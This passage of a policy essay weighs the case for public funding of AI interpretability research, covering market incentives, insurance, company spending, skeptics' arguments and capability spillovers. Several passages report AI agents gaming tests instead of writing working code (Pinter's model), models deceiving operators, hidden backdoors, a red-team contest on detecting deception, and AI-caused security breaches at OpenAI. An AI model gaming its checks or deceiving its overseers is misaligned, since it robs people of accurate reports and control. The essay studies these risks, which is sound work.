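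Some evidence supports the other side. DARPA's earlier programme found that explanations helped users most when the AI was wrong. A systematic review cited in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* found that clear and relevant explanations can raise clinicians' trust, but confusing ones can lower it.

Most of these experiments tested explanations written for users, often by the model itself, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if an expert examined the model's internals and reported a fault. Interpretability could also help adoption without changing what users see, if engineers used it to find and remove the causes of errors. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* reviews research suggesting that reliability largely determines whether doctors keep using a diagnostic system. This version of the memo's argument is more promising,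 because a hospital would have a good reason to trust the improved system even if its doctors never read an explanation. However, it depends on the research producing ways to fix models as well as describe them.

### Whether open results help rivals

If American taxpayers pay for a method and its inventors publish it, Chinese companies can use it too. AI Forge's preference for open licences makes this likely. IFP acknowledges the problem in its advice on open-source AI. Public goods such as open datasets also benefit foreign developers. Most users can switch between models easily, so a lead in reliability might not keep customers for long.

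One reply is that a published paper contains only part of what its authors know. Researchers also learn which experiments fail and how to tell a real result from a misleading one, and this knowledge stays with them. A country that trains many such people may benefit even if every paper is public. Similarly, DARPA wants AI Forge to build a lasting research community and move people and ideas between universities, companies and government. The benefit depends on training enough researchers and keeping them in the country. The proposed cut in the number of graduate students NSF supports would weaken the part of the investment that is hardest for a rival to copy.

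Another reply is that the first users gain time. In the hospital example, if Chinese hospitals copy the method a year after American ones adopt it, the American hospitals lose their lead but still save $500 million every year. This is a good reply for most economic uses, because a patient in Ohio is no worse off when a patient in Shanghai gets a better diagnosis. It is weaker for weapons, because much of their value lies in having something an opponent lacks. But some defence uses keep their value even after everyone has the method. For example, IFP suggests using interpretability to find hidden backdoors, which are changes that make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. An American power company checking a foreign model for backdoors would lose nothing if the Chinese could run the same check.

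CNAS adds that countries that lead in technical frameworks have more influence over international standards, which brings economic and political benefits. An American test for interpretability could become the one that foreign buyers ask for, and American companies would know it best. Researchers would first have to agree on a test.

Leakage can increase the safety return. If a Chinese developer uses an American method to discover that its model is deceiving its operators, Americans are safer too. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argue that a focus on winning the race plays down the danger to both countries of powerful AI systems outside any human's control. A funder who cares mainly about safety should therefore want rivals to copy the work, unless they are likely to use it to build more dangerous models.

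### The difficulty of showing a national lead

The memo proposes that the United States "maintain a lead" in interpretability, which assumes that it has one. The assumption is plausible because American companies produced many of the best-known methods, but there is no agreed way to measure a lead. CNAS's investment figures cover AI as a whole, so they don't show whether the difference in interpretability is large or small.

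Research is also hard to assign to a single country. Google DeepMind belongs to an American company but has its headquarters in London. Chinese researchers work with American models and methods. In 2024, for example, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai published a large collection of sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1, an open model from the American company Meta. This work and China's state research plan on explainable AI show that Chinese scientists are active in the field, but not whether they are ahead or behind. Counting papers would not settle that question, because companies may keep their most useful methods secret and one good tool can be worth more than many minor papers.

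The memo acknowledges a similar difficulty with companies. Officials would need to know which developers do enough interpretability work, and they might still be unable to rank companies even if they required them to disclose how they use it. The memo suggests that NIST could start developing standard measures, but concedes that this may be premature.

### Procurement, prizes and other tools

The memo first recommends that the White House name interpretability a "strategic priority" in its National AI R&D Strategic Plan. The budget office could then tell agencies to follow the plan in their budget requests, and Congress would decide how much to give them. According to IAPS, the AI Action Plan promised to include interpretability in the next edition of the Strategic Plan. The memo leaves open how agencies should spend the money, listing ordinary grants and several tools that work quite differently.

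The government pays a prize only if someone succeeds, so it risks little if nobody wins. IFP points out that federal agencies already have the legal power to offer prizes and could limit them to American entrants, although this would not stop foreigners from using a winning method once it was public. A prize also needs a goal that judges can check. Finding a backdoor that the organisers hid in a model would work, because they know the answer, but explaining how a model works is too vague. Teams have to pay for their own research until they win, which favours those that already have money.

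Tax credits reach companies that would never apply for a grant, but they can be an expensive way to buy new research. Suppose a company already spends $50 million a year on interpretability, and a 20% credit leads it to spend $55 million. The government gives up $11 million in tax to get $5 million of extra work. A company could also relabel ordinary debugging as interpretability, and tax officials would find it hard to object without an agreed definition. The memo also suggests a credit for businesses that adopt interpretable AI, which would raise the same problem for buyers.

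With an advance market commitment, the government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet if someone makes one that meets its requirements. It might offer $20 million for a tool that finds nine out of ten hidden backdoors and raises few false alarms. Developers could invest with more confidence, and taxpayers would pay nothing if no tool met the requirements. IFP suggests that defence and intelligence agencies write the requirements. If they chose the wrong ones, companies would build a tool that met them but was of little other use. IFP also proposes that agencies act as a "buyer of first resort", buying interpretability products before private demand has developed.

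The memo's third recommendation is that federal agencies prefer interpretable AI when making purchases, especially for high-stakes uses. Agencies would add the risk of using a poorly understood system to its cost. If an opaque system costs $10 million and a better-understood one costs $11 million, an agency that values the opaque system's added risk at $2 million should buy the better-understood one. The $2 million is hard to estimate. The memo acknowledges that the policy would require a defined ranking of interpretability efforts, which nobody has. Without one, a supplier might win a contract by attaching fluent explanations to its product, and the experiments on trust suggest that buyers would give those explanations too much weight.

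The Pentagon's current buying rules also work against the idea. Hegseth's strategy makes "model objectivity" and speed primary criteria, and it calls for suppliers to deliver new models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to study a model's internals. Disputes over other issues can also decide who gets a contract. The department had awarded OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, but President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026. Anthropic, which publishes some of the best-known interpretability research, had tried to rule out the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The four contracts would total at most $800 million, less than 1% of what American firms invested in AI in 2024, so a purchasing preference alone may do little to change how companies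 build their models.

A disclosure rule would be easier to write. Nonnecke, in *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan*, notes that federal purchasing rules on political bias would have developers disclose prompts, specifications and evaluations. Agencies could also ask companies which interpretability tests they had run and what they had found. This would give agencies useful information without requiring them to rank the companies.

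The memo's second recommendation, that agencies sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, does not depend on a ranking either. Government experts would attack a system intended for high-stakes use, perhaps one that helps intelligence analysts, and record how it failed. Interpretability researchers would then look for the cause inside the model and try to fix it. Officials could repeat the attacks to see whether the fix had worked, and compare its cost with that of retraining the model or adding a filter.

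## Whether companies will pay for enough of this research themselves

AI companies profit from understanding their own models, and several run interpretability teams without public money. The case for public funding depends on whether companies will spend much less on this research than would be best for everyone, and whether grants would pay for work that companies would not have done themselves.

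### Why a company might spend too little

Rivals can copy a published safety method for far less than it cost to develop, and secrecy gives only partial protection. Trout notes that California, where many of the industry's staff work, does not enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers can take what they have learned to a competitor.

Many of the benefits also go to people who will never be customers. If a chatbot invents a refund policy, the business using it complains or changes supplier, so developers compete to fix the fault. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, most of the victims have had no dealings with its developer. Such disasters are also rare, so a developer that made one less likely would struggle to prove it to buyers. Trout expects competition to produce considerable research on faults that affect customers, but too little on preventing disasters.

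A company also cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $200 billion and the developer responsible is worth $50 billion. Research that cut the chance of the disaster by one percentage point would save society $2 billion on average. It would save the company at most $500 million, because the company has only $50 billion to lose. If the research cost $1 billion, the company would turn it down.

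Trout considered which developers could survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Anthropic and OpenAI might have raised the money from investors. Trout had expected bankruptcy to be the main problem but came to think the race for customers matters more. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on research and development in 2024, more than its revenue that year, and a company in that position needs results it can sell soon.

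Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. This is weak evidence about interpretability in particular, because the question covered safety research in general and asked for opinions about priorities rather than spending figures.

### A model of ordinary errors

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out part of this argument mathematically. The analysis assumes that one provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. In Tsoy's example, the businesses are travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot cuts their costs, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. The provider bears none of this loss directly. Both the provider and the agencies can pay to make the chatbot safer, for instance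 by collecting more training data.

The provider moves first and decides how much safety work to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee, decides how much further safety work to do itself, and finally decides how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale, before the fee, is:

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The term a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of errors before anyone does further safety work. The agency's own safety work, k, helps only that agency, while the provider's, n, helps all of them. β sets how quickly errors fall as the work accumulates. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general training only partly carries over to the travel business.

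Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. An agency that reduces its errors has lower costs and can take customers from the others, which benefits that agency but not the group. For five agencies with moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β set to 1, Tsoy's formulas give a safety level about 53% above the one that would maximise industry profit. The same level is about 3% below the best one when customers' gains are also counted, so in this example the extra spending does not harm the public.

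The provider's safety work saves every agency money, but the provider can recover that value only through fees, and the agencies keep part of the gain. Suppose the provider charges a subscription and has half the bargaining power in each negotiation, and ρ is also one half. If the agencies do some safety work of their own, the provider does only about a quarter of the amount that would be most profitable for the whole industry. The agencies would together pay for more, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has decided how much to do.

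In this case the chatbots end up just as safe, because each agency makes up the difference itself. But money is wasted, because five agencies pay separately for work the provider could have done once. If the provider does so much of the work that the agencies do none, its decision sets the level of safety, and it may spend less or more than would maximize industry profit.

A government choosing whom to subsidise would need to know whether customers are still doing their own safety work. Tsoy finds that if they are, subsidising them makes the products safer. A subsidy to the provider would only save duplicated effort until customers stop doing that work, after which it would make the products safer.

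Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors, such as bad advice and offensive language, but not catastrophes. The safety work in it is more training with known methods, which produces no discoveries. The model gives a reason to think that customers won't pay a developer for all the safety it creates. But it has only one provider, so no rival can copy what that provider learns, and such copying is the main reason to expect too little interpretability research.

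### Market discipline and shared risk

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether markets would restrain AI agents that don't do what their owners want. Suppose a software company gives an agent computing capacity to write code, and the agent uses part of it to score well on tests without producing working software. The agent's objective combines the company's expected profit with the test score, so it divides the capacity such that a little more for either use would add the same amount to its objective.

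Prices limit how far agents are diverted from useful work. When agents across the economy do less of it, companies hire fewer programmers and their wages fall. Lower wages make additional useful AI work more profitable, which draws agents back to it.

But in Pinter's model, diversion also raises the chance of a disaster that hits every company. If companies face a 10% chance of losing 60% of their income, the expected profit from useful work falls by 6%. The test score is still worth as much to the agent as before, so the agent diverts more capacity. A company deciding how much AI to install takes the common risk as given, although the companies create it together.

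Pinter then lets companies pay for verification, such as hidden tests that are harder to cheat. An interpretability tool that revealed when an agent was gaming a test could do the same job. Companies do not always buy too little verification. When all of them verify more, useful output and wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes some of the improvement. People would be slightly better off if every company verified a little less, unless there is a common risk, in which case the answer depends on the values used in the model. The result is clearer when companies all move a little money from AI capacity to verification, which makes people better off.

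To gauge the size of the problem, Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and that the chance of a common loss in a year is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Two of their 36 other scenarios put that chance at about 68% and 83%. These values are language models' guesses, so the results show how Pinter's economic model behaves more than how large the danger is. The companies in Pinter's model also buy verification that already exists. A grant to invent a better method that every company could use would have benefits that neither economist counts.

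### Making companies share the cost through insurance

Governments could try to correct the shortfall without paying for research. Trout proposes that the law require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own. The mutual would have to pay claims after a disaster, so it would have a reason to fund research that makes disasters less likely. Its members would share the cost, and no rival could benefit from the results without contributing.

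The $10 million probe from the first section earns $6 million for the company that pays for it and $20 million for everyone else. If $9 million of that $20 million goes to rival developers, a mutual that includes them all could gain $15 million, more than the probe's cost, and should fund it. If rivals gain only $3 million, the members' total is $9 million and they would turn the probe down, although society would still be $16 million better off with it. Where bystanders can sue, compulsory insurance narrows the gap between the members' gain and society's, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims for the members to pay.

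Trout's precedent is nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American industry, including its careful operators. The operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and conduct research. Their mutual insurer now requires membership of the institute and uses its inspections when setting premiums. The operators already had liability insurance from a conventional insurer before the accident, but that insurance did not prevent it. A federal regulator could also take away their licences, so the mutual was not their only reason to be careful.

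Insurers would probably pay for only some interpretability research. Trout doubts that they would fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their policyholders' products, and lists mechanistic interpretability only as a field that would "possibly" benefit. Insurers also cannot cover human extinction. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, still considers public grants essential. Compulsory insurance would move part of the bill from taxpayers to developers, and probably their customers, but governments would have to pass a law to require it, which they don't have to do to award a grant.

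### What companies, investors and donors already pay for

Companies already pay for some interpretability research, which the theory above has to account for. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each employed interpretability researchers for years, though none appears to publish what the work costs. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an overview of one part of the field, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on that part. The researchers it names include company and university staff. If each full-time equivalent cost $500,000 a year in salary, overheads and computing, the annual total would be $50 million to $100 million. The $500,000 is a guess, and the headcount leaves out other kinds of interpretability work.

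Venture funding is easier to trace. Goodfire, the best-documented interpretability startup, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to PR Newswire's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation*. The amount raised is more than sixteen times the National Science Foundation's grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric, although Goodfire can spread the money over several years and spend it on products and partnerships as well as research.

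OpenAI considered spending far more, over $5 billion, to buy the interpretability startup Goodfire. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The price under discussion was more than five times NSF's whole AI budget for 2025. But the money would have gone to Goodfire's owners, so the price shows how much OpenAI valued the company's staff and methods, not how much new research the deal would have produced.

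OpenAI and Goodfire did not agree on a sale. A Chinese account of the talks, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, reports that Goodfire's managers thought staying independent might be worth more in the long run, because the company could then sell its services to several developers. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, already owned a small part of Goodfire. It had invested $1 million in 2025, its first direct investment in another startup.

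A supplier like Goodfire can solve part of the spillover problem by selling the same method to competing developers. Because each of them pays, the supplier can afford research that no single developer would fund. A developer that uses a method only on its own models earns nothing when rivals benefit from it. The supplier still can't charge bystanders who benefit, and it has a commercial reason to keep its best tools away from people who haven't paid.

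Philanthropists pay for some of the work that has no obvious buyer. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a programme for academics and non-profits, built around a contest between red teams and blue teams. The blue teams must use interpretability tools to find deceptive behaviour in language models without knowing beforehand what it is. This is harder than explaining a known fault, and a company that sells such tools may not want to sponsor the test. Eric Schmidt, co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, also invested in Goodfire. Where such donors are active, a government grant may replace a donation even if no company would have paid for the work.

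### What companies get from it

Debugging is the most immediate benefit. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire and three other organisations work inside the company as "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training to find faults. They will also publish findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's staff. If they discover halfway through a $100 million training run that it is going wrong, they could save the company up to $50 million. Savings like that give a developer a reason to pay for the research even if it doesn't care about the public.

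Better control could also bring in new customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees with the Federation of American Scientists that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes work. The surveys in the previous section suggest that opacity is seldom the main obstacle. But Amodei decides how Anthropic spends its money, so if he overestimates the commercial benefit, Anthropic will do more interpretability research than profit alone would justify.

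Some companies hope to sell what they learn. Goodfire identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model that the company Prima Mente had built from epigenetic data, which records chemical changes that affect how genes work. Goodfire also works with the Mayo Clinic. These details come from SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose headline figure is wrong; the text gives the correct $150 million. Medical work like this could be very useful without revealing much about whether a chatbot is safe.

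Reputation and regulation also affect what companies fund. OpenAI announced its assessors in the same week that California sued it over the attack on Hugging Face. It said the assessments would support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks nobody was forcing it to. If ITPro is right, the work could shrink once the pressure eases. A company could also meet a promise of independent assessment with tests of behaviour alone, so pressure for more safety checks may not produce more interpretability research.

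### Work that companies may leave undone

Companies have less reason to pay for replication. The dispute over Nick Cammarata's essay on tangled networks is an example. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, used AI tools to find one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons.

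thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing that 1.7% directly with the 90% that Cammarata estimates for a newer model. Some OpenAI staff called the essay historic, while interpretability specialists were much calmer. An independent team could settle part of the argument by labelling the same neurons under rules agreed beforehand. Every developer would benefit from the answer, so each would prefer that somebody else paid for it.

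But the same essay is also evidence that companies sometimes fund longer-term work. A startup with investors to satisfy paid for many months of basic research and then gave the results away. The startup may have benefited, since The Information reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the acquisition talks. Publishing can attract customers, recruits and acquirers, which may be worth more to some companies than secrecy.

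Small and negative results bring less attention, and researchers everywhere tend to leave them unpublished. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) does report minor findings that the company's interpretability team is unlikely ever to turn into papers. Anthropic chooses which failures to include, and the team asks readers to treat the findings like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Such reports may save other researchers from trying something that doesn't work, but they can't replace a careful study of what failed.

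Companies also have little reason to keep shared tools working on other companies' models, or to provide the computing that a university would need to use them. Developers do release some code, and researchers from rival organisations sometimes work together. For example, Shallow Review lists a survey of research on circuits (the groups of connected parts that carry out a task inside a network) whose contributors include Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The National Deep Inference Fabric maintains tools and provides computing for open models, which makes it one of the better candidates for public money.

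Developers have even less reason, and much less opportunity, to look inside their competitors' models. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models. OpenAI called the exercise "first-of-its-kind", which suggests how rare such work had been. The tests examined how the models behaved, including whether they could be jailbroken and whether they gave false answers. Examining the models' internals would have required each company to give the other access to its most valuable secrets.

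An outside group can get more access, but the developer decides how much. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. A university with a large grant but no such agreement would learn even less. Public money can pay for researchers and computers, but access to a private model requires the developer's consent or a law requiring it.

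The largest gap in company funding may be for research that takes a long time to become useful, now that the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have turned away from trying to understand whole networks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one of the examples that influenced him was Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being evaluated.

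Profit is not the only reason companies have abandoned some of this research. Nanda argues that practical work is the better route to safety, and he could be right. If so, a government that funded the abandoned research would be supporting work that well-informed people chose not to do. Cammarata's results support the opposite view, because they came from the slow study of individual neurons, an approach others had given up as hopeless. A funder could reasonably support a few ambitious projects without being sure who is right, as long as it did not treat their unpopularity with companies as proof of their value.

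### How much public money would add

Nobody appears to have compared interpretability projects that won public grants with similar ones that did not, so there is no measure of how much of the funded research would have happened without the grants. Even a rough estimate is difficult, because companies do not disclose their budgets and outsiders cannot tell whether a company spent less on a subject after the government began to fund it.

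Private spending does help with particular projects. A tool that monitors a developer's own training run probably doesn't need a grant, since OpenAI has brought in Goodfire to do that. One of AI Forge's two remaining interpretability challenges, predicting failures as they emerge, is a similar problem. Because the programme pays universities rather than developers, it is less likely to give a company money for work it has already budgeted for. But a university team could still spend a year on a problem Goodfire has already solved without publishing the solution.

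Evidence about additionality will also go out of date quickly. A grant might have paid for work that nobody else would fund in 2024, but the same grant might compete with several investors in 2027. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire grew after its own security breaches. Another serious incident could increase private spending again, and a long period without one might reduce it.

Public funding can sometimes add value even when a company is doing the same work. In the first section's example, a probe costs $10 million to develop and could produce $26 million in benefits. A large company that could capture $12 million of those benefits would develop the probe without a grant, so public funding would be unnecessary if the company published its work. If it kept the probe secret, however, nobody would receive the other $14 million in benefits. The government could then spend $10 million on a public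 version and still leave society $4 million better off, despite paying for the same discovery twice.

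## The case against spending public money on it

Research that no company would pay for can still be a poor use of public money. Some opponents expect interpretability research to fail, and others worry that its findings will help companies build more dangerous models. Critics also question whether governments can run such a programme well and whether there are enough trained researchers to fund.

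### Whether a model has readable parts

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued against much of the field in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They criticized mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand models by working up from neurons and circuits.

Hendrycks and Hiscott first argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the mind. A large model has a huge number of parts that influence one another weakly, and its behaviour comes from how they combine. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott also think that models are powerful because of this complexity, so they do not expect better models to be easier to interpret.

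The next premise is that a frontier model is too large to describe fully in terms a person can follow. Its weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time, which is less than a kilobyte, so the description would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If so short a description could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A readable description must therefore leave things out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. If a description correctly predicted 99.9% of a model's answers, and the model gave 100 million answers a day, the description would be wrong about 100,000 of them every day, and nobody would know in advance which ones.

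Finally, they list five lines of interpretability work since 2015 that raised hopes and then disappointed, and call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent". They want funders to scale the work down, but not end it, and to plan on the assumption that it will fail. *The limited upside of interpretability* adds that the most efficient way to find out what a complex agent will do in an environment may be to run it there. If so, studying its internals beforehand could not replace testing.

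Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather support representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, and AI Frontiers credits it with making models more honest and harder to attack. But representation engineering also studies a model's internals and is closely related to the probes and steering described in the first section. A government could accept their whole argument and still fund interpretability by moving money from tracing circuits to studying broader patterns.

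In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to these premises by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They should therefore be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on studying. This is a fair answer to the comparison with weather and brains, because no meteorologist can record every molecule and run the same storm again. It doesn't answer the objection about size, since a researcher can see every part of a model and still have no short way to describe it.

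Nick Cammarata's work at Goodfire challenges the first premise more directly. In the passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata reports that bigger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and that explaining one neuron limits what its neighbours could mean, as in a crossword. One neuron seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture of "pr", coded web addresses and some Bengali text, but when Cammarata decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words too. Cammarata suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding one part of it, which is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and Hiscott expect.

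Even if researchers could label every neuron correctly, they would have a catalogue of millions of entries and would still have to find the few that matter in a rare failure. Some research does leave room for optimism about reading neurons. Arora and colleagues built a method for tracing circuits directly through ordinary neurons, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that superposition, a common reason for thinking neurons unreadable, is still an unproven hypothesis about large language models.

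Many interpretability researchers accept part of the criticism and defend partial understanding instead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda, of Google DeepMind, as saying in 2025 that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He no longer expects the field to provide the guarantees some people want. He told 80,000 Hours that safety needs a portfolio of methods, and that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he considers simple and boring but effective.

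The portfolio argument holds even if we don't understand most of the model. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80 out of 100 dangerous faults, and a probe catches half of those the tests miss. Adding the probe then cuts the number of undetected faults from 20 to 10. The benefit would be smaller if the probe tended to miss the same faults as the tests, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases is a reason to think it might.

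The practical work that Nanda defends is also the work companies are most willing to pay for, which is a problem for public funders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has urged researchers in universities as well as companies to take the practical approach. If they all did, public grants might add little to what industry already does.

Whether the money would do more good elsewhere depends mostly on the chance of success. Suppose a $10 million project to trace circuits would bring $300 million in benefits if it worked. It is worth funding if the chance of success is above about 3.3% and no other project offers a better return. The expected benefit is $30 million if the chance is estimated at 10%, but only $3 million if it is estimated at 1%. Past disappointments are evidence for the lower estimate, though Potts has seen several dismissed fields, including neural networks, become central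 to AI. But a list of fields that recovered leaves out the ones that never did, so it can't be used to estimate the chance of success.

Potts also says that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams attacking the model in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability for when such tests began to fail. AI Forge already divides its work among interpretability, control and robustness. The opportunity cost argument is therefore stronger against the Institute for Progress's proposal for a single project on the scale of the Human Genome Project than against the few million dollars a year that AI Forge seems likely to spend on interpretability.

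### Helping to build stronger models

A capability spillover can happen only if the research at least partly succeeds. The best-documented case began with Anthropic's work on induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the word "Harry" appears again, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter".

In December 2022 another group of researchers published H3, a new design for language models. They said the induction-heads paper had helped inspire it, according to *Interpretability externalities case study*. Standard language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each word with the others, so the computation grows with n², where n is the length of the text. H3 largely replaces attention with a component whose computation grows with n log n. If a text grows from 1,000 words to 100,000, n² becomes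 10,000 times larger, while n log n becomes only about 167 times larger. A later design, Hyena, built on H3 and drew on the same Anthropic research.

Potts also cites Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 developed a way to see which parts of an image influenced a network and used it to find an image classifier that was then among the best in the world. A more recent example is the discovery of "register tokens", which improved models that process images. He also gives interpretability, broadly defined, some credit for better ways of representing word order, which helped models handle very long texts. Potts offers these cases to show that the field is useful, but someone worried about making AI more capable could use them as a reason not to fund it.

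Companies now use interpretability during training as well. Goodfire's 2026 research includes a method that uses a model's features as rewards to reduce false statements, and another that predicts what a model will learn from a dataset before training starts. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, discusses extending this to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Researchers could see which feature the training was about to strengthen and stop that from happening. A developer could use this to keep a model from learning to deceive, or to make it better at a task with dangerous uses.

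Others argue that very little of this has mattered. One commenter on the H3 case knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had reached the best models and survived as they grew. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) likewise concluded that studying particular networks had produced very few capability gains that would not have happened anyway. They wrote that most progress had come from broad insights and trial and error. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as interpretability. The H3 discussion includes a short list of additions to neural networks that did last, one of which is better representation of word order. Potts counts that as interpretability, though a stricter definition would exclude it.

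Hobbhahn and Chan expect interpretability to become more useful for safety and capabilities together, since both uses come from understanding models better. The field may have done little to strengthen models so far only because it was too far behind them to do much of anything, so its record is only mildly reassuring. Nanda made a similar point in comments that Hobbhahn and Chan published, though he thought interpretability research was far better on balance than most work on capabilities.

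Even if a finding is equally useful for making AI powerful and for making it safe, companies may not use it equally for both. More people work on making AI powerful, and that task is probably easier, so on this view most new knowledge will go into stronger models. Another commenter on the H3 case replied that new knowledge can help the easier task less, because one more way to improve a model adds little if developers already have many, while a workable method for a problem that nobody can solve would add a great deal. The reply seems right for a tool that detects deception, and less so for general discoveries about how networks compute.

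An interpretability finding can produce both an economic gain and a safety loss. If it makes models cheaper to run, customers get the same service from fewer resources. If it also brings a dangerous capability forward by a month, defenders lose that time. Both effects are smaller if another team would soon have made the same discovery by trial and error. A funder who counts better models in the economic return must also count any damage they bring forward.

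Hobbhahn and Chan suggest showing the riskiest findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. Nate Soares, another researcher they consulted, would prefer a large community that shares its work internally and agrees not to use it to build stronger models. Nanda opposes secrecy because the field needs many more people, including academics who care about capabilities. Public programmes have less freedom to withhold findings than private groups, since AI Forge expects open licences and much of the case for public money depends on publication. Stephen Casper, also consulted by Hobbhahn and Chan, argues that work too risky to publish is often better left undone. Public programmes can choose their subjects more carefully, and could favour research on hidden backdoors or on a model's values over general studies of how networks learn.

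### Government as a funder

Critics who doubt that governments can manage this research can point to recent leadership turnover at CAISI, the US federal testing centre. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, and Raman, who runs NIST, took over temporarily.

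In June administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. By November the centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics feared officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry, though others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

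The halt to publication matters most for the funding argument, because if officials can withhold results, taxpayers may pay for a method that helps hardly anyone.

But CAISSI mainly tests models, so its troubles are weaker evidence about research grants. Universities that win AI Forge awards employ their own staff, and the programme requires projects to qualify as "fundamental research", which scientists ordinarily publish. Politicians can still cut the budget or change the subjects, as they can with any grant programme, but they would find it harder to stop 20 universities from publishing than to stop one office in the Commerce Department.

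Britain's experience also suggests that poor management is avoidable. Transformer puts CAISSI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting its annual $10 million and a $10 million loan spread over two years. The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. OpenAI and Anthropic listed several weaknesses that the British institute found in their 2026 models, but none that CAISSI found. CAISSI has strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on language models at OpenAI. Transformer blames CAISSI's weakness on a lack of money and authority.

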